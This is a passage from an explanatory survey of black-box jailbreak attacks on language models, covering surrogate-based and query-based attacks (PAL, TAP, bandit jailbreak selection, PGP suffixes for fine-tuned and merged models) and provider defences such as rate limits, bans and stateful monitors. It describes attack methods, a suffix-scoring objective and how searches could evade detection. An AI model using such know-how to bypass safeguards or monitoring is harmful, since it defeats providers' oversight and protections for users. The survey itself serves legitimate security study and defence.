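| Target | PAL success | PAL queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 84% | 2,800 | 80% | 23 |
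| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 74% | 6,100 | 58% | 29 |

These are PAL's results with surrogate training, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks. PAL sent the target more than 100 times as many queries as TAP, so using a surrogate doesn't guarantee that an attack will send few enough queries to avoid notice.

PAL was still cheaper by the paper's estimate, at $0.88 per success on the newer version compared with $1.68 for TAP. But most of TAP's cost came from using GPT-4 as the judge, while PAL's estimate includes no judging cost because the researchers read the replies themselves.

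#### What queries add to a surrogate

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) compared a query-based attack with transfer alone. The goal was to make the target output an exact harmful string, which is harder than getting it to comply in its own words. The attack made GPT-3.5 produce strings that transfer attacks couldn't elicit, and it evaded OpenAI's safety classifier and Llama Guard nearly 100% of the time.

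This is good evidence that an attacker with a surrogate should also query the target if possible, but it isn't evidence that an attacker who can query the target needs a surrogate. Hayase and colleagues also built a version of the attack that doesn't use one.

Both this attack and PAL relied on interface features that have since changed. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PAL can't attack a model whose API offers neither log probabilities nor logit bias. TriageFuzz needs only text from the target, so its lead over PAIR and TAP is better evidence on whether surrogates help against current interfaces, although the surrogate isn't the only difference between TriageFuzz and those two attacks.

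### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker can also use a surrogate to find out which existing jailbreaks are worth sending. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull.

The program starts with 70 known jailbreaks, all equally likely to be chosen. For each practice request, it picks one jailbreak, applies it to the request and sends the result to a model. A judge then determines whether the jailbreak worked, and the program adjusts the probabilities so that successful jailbreaks are chosen more often. After 9,036 practice requests, it applies what it has learned to 1,239 new ones. Trying every jailbreak on every practice request would instead take about 630,000 queries.

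An attacker can practice on a different model from the target. The table shows success rates on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, after practice on four different models with the EXP3 algorithm.

| Practice model | Success on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 82% |

Practising on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma lowered the attacker's success rate by two percentage points but kept all 9,036 practice queries away from the target. A Llama model from another company worked just as well as the surrogate, so the surrogate didn't need to belong to the target's family. The program used only the surrogate's replies, not its weights, so the benefit of open weights was that the attacker could practise in private.

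However, these targets were fairly easy to attack. Across the 15 open models in the study, 44% of the test requests succeeded on average without any jailbreak, and one well-known jailbreak raised that to 73%. An attacker would need little practice to find something that works on such models.

A surrogate is probably less useful if the target has unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20B, the jailbreak that did well on average worked only 6% of the time, while a bandit trained directly on gpt-oss-20B reached 49%. The best jailbreaks for this model differed from the best ones for other models, so training on another model could have led the attacker to choose less effective ones.

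The only closed target was xAI's Grok, where the attack succeeded 21% of the time after practice on Llama 3.1 8B. Shukla and colleagues call this test preliminary and say that success rates varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day. The 21% could reflect Grok's filters, a bad match between the two models, or a target model that is harder to jailbreak.

### When the target is built on a public model

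A surrogate should be most informative when the target is a modified copy of it. Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model for their own product and offer the product only through an interface. The fine-tuned weights are private, but an attacker can still download the original model and use it as the surrogate.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with eight public chat models. They fine-tuned each one on five sets of general, coding or mathematics examples, then attacked the fine-tuned models using the original model as the surrogate.

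Ordinary GCG suffixes can transfer far better to fine-tuned versions of a model they were optimised on than to other models in the same family. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B succeeded on 40.2% of requests to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6% of requests to fine-tuned versions of the larger Llama 2 13B.

#### Searching for suffixes that survive fine-tuning

The paper's own attack, PGP, is designed to predict which jailbreaks will still work after fine-tuning. The attacker first fine-tunes a few copies of the public model or downloads copies that others have fine-tuned. The attacker then makes many jailbreaks on the public model and records which ones also work on the copies. Finally, the attacker trains a simple classifier to find a direction in the public model's hidden states that separates the jailbreaks that carry over from those that don't. For Llama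 2 7B, this classifier was right about 75% of the time on a fine-tuned model that wasn't used to train it.

Finally, the program searches for a suffix that moves the prompt in the right direction:

score = (hidden state with suffix − hidden state without it) · (u + λv)

Here u is the direction associated with success on the public model, v is the average direction associated with transfer, and λ is the weight on v. The program averages this score over several layers.

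The table shows success rates on five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Attack | What it used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Queries to the target | 0% |
| TAP | Queries to the target | 3–5% |
| GCG | The public model | 21–27% |
| PGP | The public model | 66–78% |
| PGP | The public model and queries to the target | 75–85% |
| GCG | The target's own weights | 46–50% |

Querying the target raised PGP's average from about 70% to 79%, so an attacker who had the right public model gained only a little from this. In this version, the attacker used the target's replies to train the classifier, not to revise each prompt.

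The gap between TAP and PGP is much larger, but it exaggerates the value of a surrogate. PAIR and TAP also do badly on the original Llama 2 7B, but Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search broke that model on every request without a surrogate. A stronger query-only attack might have come much closer to PGP here.

Fine-tuning in the main experiments was also fairly light, with a single pass through the examples. Further training on human preferences lowered PGP's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, but the attack still worked on at least 54% of requests.

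#### Merged models

Developers can also combine several fine-tuned copies of a model by adding up their changes to the weights. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who knows the public model, but not which copies were combined, can jailbreak the combined model.

If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the changes that each round of fine-tuning made, the merged weights are

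merged model = public model + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

The attack alternates between improving a suffix against the current mixture and changing the α values to find the mixture that best resists that suffix. A suffix that still works after this process should depend less on any one mixture.

Zhe and colleagues built the surrogates from three fine-tuned copies and the targets from the other two. Average success rates ranged from 61.3% to 89.1% across six public models. GCG suffixes made on the unmodified public model had success rates of only 11.0% to 23.5%, but those attacks used a different search method as well as a different surrogate.

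#### How much the right ancestor matters

The two studies got different results when the attacker picked the wrong public model. Zhe and colleagues found that success was much lower when the surrogate and the target had different ancestors. In *One Leak Away*, the right ancestor usually worked best, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%. Prompts made on Qwen 7B even worked better on fine-tuned versions of a DeepSeek model than on those of Qwen 7B.

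The studies share two researchers. They also use the same five fine-tuning datasets, so the datasets can't explain the difference. The results may differ because some attacks depend more than others on the details of a particular model. That would fit the bandit results, where practice on Llama was good enough for Gemma because the program was choosing among jailbreaks that already worked on many models.

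An attacker often knows which model a product is built on. Tan and colleagues point out that Replit and Phind, which make coding tools, have said publicly that they fine-tuned open models. They also cite research that identified the underlying model from queries alone with more than 90% accuracy.

As a defence, they propose secretly rearranging the public model's weights before fine-tuning it, without changing its output. They report that this cut PGP's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 18.2%. It is hard to see why it would work so well. They argue that the attacker's directions no longer match the protected model's hidden states, but the attacker sends text, and before fine-tuning the rearranged model responds to text exactly as the public one does. Any protection must therefore come from a difference in how the model changes during fine-tuning.

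#### Closed frontier models

These results don't transfer directly to Claude, GPT or Gemini, because their developers haven't released the models they are built on. The targets in both studies were also built on public chat models that already refused harmful requests, so the attacker had a copy of nearly the same safety training.

An open model that shares only a developer with the target is less closely related to it. Conversations that had jailbroken OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B worked no better on OpenAI's GPT-5 than on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

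Sitawarin and colleagues note that an open model might also resemble a closed one because its developers trained it on the closed model's answers. An attacker could deliberately train a surrogate this way. If the training that Angell and colleagues used to make open models more alike also works when the teacher is a closed model, an attacker could build a better surrogate without sending any harmful requests. But the surrogate would learn only the closed model's ordinary answers, not its refusals.

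The studies of fine-tuned and merged models therefore matter most for companies that sell products built on open-weight models. For the largest closed models, they suggest what would happen if the underlying weights leaked.

### Does a surrogate make the attack less visible?

The remaining argument for a surrogate is that the provider can't see work done on the attacker's own computer, while each harmful query gives the provider a chance to notice the account. If the provider flagged each harmful query independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an attacker would have a 0.999^q chance of making q queries without being flagged. That chance is 98% for the 23 queries that TAP averaged on the older GPT-3.5, but only 6% for PAL's 2,800.

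So how many queries a surrogate saves depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done. PAL needed fewer queries per success than RAL but far more than TAP. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would do better with TAP than with PAL, even though TAP has no surrogate. TriageFuzz is better evidence that surrogates help, because it succeeded more often than TAP under the same small query limit.

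Researchers have measured parts of this saving. The estimates for PAL and RAL suggest that a surrogate roughly halved the queries per success on Llama 2 7B. Shukla and colleagues show that an attacker can move thousands of practice queries to another model and lose only two points on Gemma 3 27B. Both targets had open weights, and neither experiment included a provider watching for attacks.

Sending fewer queries doesn't necessarily reduce flags proportionally. A surrogate removes many weak candidates, but the rest still contain harmful requests, and PAL sends thousands of nearly identical versions of each. Shukla and colleagues mention detection as a risk of sending many queries, but their main experiments measure success rates, not how often a provider would notice. The comparison between PAL and RAL doesn't measure detection either.

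Practicing on a surrogate also helps less when a separate safeguard classifier does most of the blocking. An open chat model can stand in for the hosted model, but it gives no information about the classifier. The attacker would need a surrogate for the classifier too, or would have to learn from which queries the provider blocks, as BPJ does.

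## Can providers detect the search itself?

A finished jailbreak may need only one message, which the safeguards accept. But finding it usually takes many messages, most of which fail, and the provider receives all of them.

### The traces of a search

The messages in a search resemble each other. Best-of-N sends the same request repeatedly with new misspellings, and BPJ tries slightly different prefixes on closely related texts. TAP changes the wording more, but it deletes any prompt that strays from the original request, so the meaning stays much the same. A search also produces many refusals or blocks. Half of the requests that Hughes and colleagues sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not succeeded after 250 attempts, and few honest users would ask the same thing 250 times. The longest searches produce an unusual volume of traffic as well.

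The table applies two rate limits and a ban rule to three searches: TAP with the 24 queries that Franco allowed it, Best-of-N with its maximum of 10,000, and the 660,000-query BPJ search against Anthropic's classifiers. The first limit is the 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user in 2019, according to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). The second limit and the ban rule are hypothetical. The ban rule assumes that the provider blocks half the queries and closes an account at its 50th block.

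| | TAP, 24 queries | Best-of-N, 10,000 queries | BPJ, 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search is for | One request | One request | A prefix that works on many questions |
| Shortest time at 1,800 queries a minute | 1 second | 6 minutes | 6 hours |
| Shortest time at 100 queries a day | Same day | 100 days | 18 years |
| Accounts used under the ban rule | 1 | 100 | 6,600 |

Rate limits alone do little to stop these searches. A limit of 1,800 queries a minute hardly delays any of them. A limit of 100 a day would stop the two longer ones, but it would also drive away most businesses that use the API, and an attacker with ten accounts could send ten times as many queries.

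Bans are a bigger obstacle to BPJ, the longest search, than to Best-of-N. If each account needs its own phone number or payment card, 6,600 accounts would cost far more than the $330 spent on BPJ's queries. The BPJ researchers had accounts that were exempt from bans, but UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. An organised group could obtain the hundred accounts that Best-of-N might need. If the provider counts only blocks by a safeguard classifier, and not the model's own refusals, a Best-of-N search on a subject without such a classifier might never trigger a ban.

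The 24-query search would probably escape both measures, because it looks like an ordinary user persistently retrying a refused request. A monitor that compares queries across accounts might detect it, but only if the monitor can identify 24 differently worded queries as the same request, or if the attacker reuses the method for other requests.

Most attackers would want more than one answer, which narrows the gap in query counts. For 100 requests, TAP would send up to 2,400 queries. Best-of-N would send about 220,000 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on just the 22 requests that never succeed. BPJ would need no further search once it had found its prefix.

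### Detection in image classification

The safeguard classifiers described so far are stateless, meaning that they judge each exchange by itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection in 2019 to protect image classifiers. An attacker who wants to fool one of these has to send many nearly identical pictures, so they designed a detector to look for the resemblance:

1. It stores each user's recent queries as short lists of numbers. A neural network computes these lists and gives similar pictures similar numbers.
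2. It measures the average distance from each new query to the 50 closest ones in the store.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, it flags the query. The provider can then close the account, and the detector empties that user's store.

An attacker would lose an account each time the detector flagged an attack. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average to succeed and triggered 288 flags along the way, or one for every 51 queries. That is the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries to compare with. The most effective disguise for the pictures reduced the number of flags to 97, and attacks that used it succeeded 76% of the time.

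Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, an honest user who sent 1,000 pictures would have only a 37% chance of never being flagged, if the errors were independent. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

Closing accounts also works only if new ones are hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested this detector against attackers who continued from another account, and the attacks succeeded 78–100% of the time. The detector caught fewer than 2% of an attack's queries because it emptied its store after every flag.

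Blacklight compares each image query with recent queries from all users and rejects the ones it flags instead of closing accounts. It rounds the image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips and uses a hash function to turn each strip into a number that an attacker can't reverse. Fifty of these numbers serve as the image's fingerprint. If two fingerprints share more than 25 numbers, Blacklight treats the newer image as part of an attack.

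Blacklight detected most attacks within seven queries and the Boundary Attack within 19 to 48, depending on the task. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, and false alarms stayed below 0.1%. A false alarm also does less harm than an account ban, since an honest user loses only one answer. The system can clear its records every day to save storage. Li and colleagues estimated that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next clearing would need about three years.

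However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that four detectors, including both of these, were highly vulnerable to attacks designed against them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer detector. In tests, an adaptive attack succeeded against it only by adding so much noise to the picture that it defeated the attack's purpose.

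Detectors of this kind cannot catch a pure transfer attack. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who does all the searching on a surrogate sends the target no sequence of queries to detect.

### The trade-off with false alarms

A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this trade-off limits how well any stateful detector can perform.

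Their simplest case is easiest to follow with queries that are single numbers. The detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same one. Honest queries are spread out, so each normally rounds to a whole number of its own. The attacker takes a natural query and sends copies with random noise added. If u is the chance that the noise pushes a copy from the middle of its interval to a different whole number, then

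detection rate ≤ 1 − u × (1 − false-alarm rate)

If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, u is about 32%, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 69% of the copies. Allowing a 10% false-alarm rate raises that limit only to 71%. If the attacker doubles the noise, the limit at a 1% false-alarm rate drops to 39%.

A real picture has thousands of values. For d values, the paper uses u^d, the chance that every value rounds differently. One different value is enough to escape this detector, so the published limit is valid but looser than necessary.

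A second theorem covers detectors that use a distance and a threshold:

detection rate ≤ P[size of the noise ≤ K × M / (1 − false-alarm rate)]

P stands for probability, and M is the average distance between two honest queries. K is at least 1 and describes how unevenly the detector's similarity measure stretches distances. When honest queries lie close together, M is small and the ceiling falls, because the detector has more difficulty distinguishing an attacker's variations from ordinary traffic.

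However, Hooda and colleagues also show that adding more noise gives an attacker a worse estimate of which direction to move in. In their tests on two sets of a million images, more noise made the attack harder to detect but less effective.

### Why text is harder

Blacklight relies on an image attacker's queries being similar to each other, which they have to be because the final picture must still look like the original. A jailbreak can look as strange as the attacker likes, so the queries used to find it don't have to be similar.

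*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) describes three further problems. First, similar pictures have similar pixels, but two prompts can ask for the same thing with few words in common, so the detector has to compare meanings. Second, honest users of language models also often send similar requests. A company that summarises customer complaints might send the same instruction thousands of times a day, and a developer might repeat one prompt while fixing a bug. Similarity alone is therefore not proof of an attack, and the monitor also has to judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful. Third, attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so the store has to cover every user's traffic.

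Honest repetition makes M small in the second theorem. The theorem assumes random noise, so it doesn't strictly apply to rewording, but the same difficulty seems likely to arise.

### A monitor for language models

The most fully described monitor of this kind appears in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026). They built it for a different problem, in which an attacker splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and gives them to AI agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

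Their monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector. The program compares this with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of related conversations from all users. The conversation joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
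3. The program sends the case for review if the request is suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold.
4. A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

The second condition in step 3 lets several mildly suspicious conversations trigger a review together when none would alone. Step 4 handles legitimate repetition, because a cluster of a thousand complaint summaries should look harmless to a model that reads a few of them. Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation, and about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

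#### Results and false alarms

Brown and colleagues hid attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web assistants. They used GPT-4.1-mini for both the standard and the stateful monitor.

| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
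| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was clearly better at every setting and caught attacks about 30% earlier. But an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may still have achieved much of what they wanted.

The false-alarm rates would be hard for a large provider to accept. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 honest ones, the monitor would refuse something in 400 honest conversations at a rate of 1.47%, and in 1,170 at 4.30%. Anthropic's newest classifier system flags 0.05% of traffic. These rates aren't directly comparable, partly because Brown and colleagues told their monitor to refuse exercises from security competitions, which many honest people work on. Still, the lower of their two rates is roughly thirty times Anthropic's.

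Real traffic also contains far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one. The monitor's advantage shrank as the share of honest traffic grew. Brown and colleagues say the monitor works much better when the provider can first filter out most of the honest traffic.

#### Repeated jailbreaks

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found ways to delay a review and to cause excessive false alarms, which led to changes in the design. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which they tried to deceive the reviewing model with fake approvals.

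The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. People trying to jailbreak the model reused variations of the same prompt even after switching accounts, so the reviewing model had several versions to compare. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off.

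This is encouraging because an automated search reuses its prompts even more than a person does. But people wrote the jailbreaks in this exercise, mostly presenting a cyberattack as routine code review or debugging, so the result is only indirect evidence about PAIR or BPJ. Sabolić and colleagues later tested this type of monitor on automated searches. It cut BPJ's success rate from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded.

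### What providers say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they act on accounts as well as single messages.

OpenAI's system depends on safety identifiers, codes that a developer attaches to requests to show which end user each one came from. A developer can make the code by hashing the user's email address, so OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

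OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide says that OpenAI blocks an identifier from all future GPT-5 requests after a high-confidence violation, and currently has no way to unblock it. The guide also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic passes set thresholds. This is a simple form of stateful detection, because the decision depends on accumulated activity rather than one request. If the customer doesn't use safety identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, so one attacker using a company's chatbot could cut off everyone else who uses it.

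The rule applies to organisations without a zero-data-retention arrangement with OpenAI. Stronger privacy protection limits monitoring because a provider can't compare new queries with old ones it has agreed not to keep. Anthropic's monitoring is also subject to retention and privacy limits, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

*Building safeguards for Claude* explains that Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can take action against accounts. Anthropic also runs classifiers after conversations have taken place to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks, according to its May 2025 *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*. These classifiers can be larger and more accurate than the live ones because no user is waiting for a reply, but they can't stop an exchange while it is happening.

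A provider that reviews flags too late to stop a search could still block the jailbreak before the attacker gets much use from it. At 1,800 queries a minute, a BPJ search would finish in six hours, perhaps before anyone at the company had looked at the flags. But Anthropic expects that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it says it can often adjust its classifiers to stop a known jailbreak within one to ten days.

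The same speed doesn't help with jailbreaks that need only one answer. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that require little guidance.

#### Honest users

Bans and blocks also affect innocent users. A biologist or security researcher may trigger a classifier many times a day with legitimate work, and could look much like an attacker if the provider only counts blocks. OpenAI asks users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send its support team the exact message and the time. Giving a response a thumbs-down may improve the system, but it doesn't immediately lift checks on the account.

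Anthropic reports that between July and December 2025 it received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number appealed. These figures cover bans for every reason, not just suspected jailbreaking. They also don't measure how often Anthropic bans the wrong person, since some wrongly banned users never appeal and a reviewer may uphold a mistaken ban.
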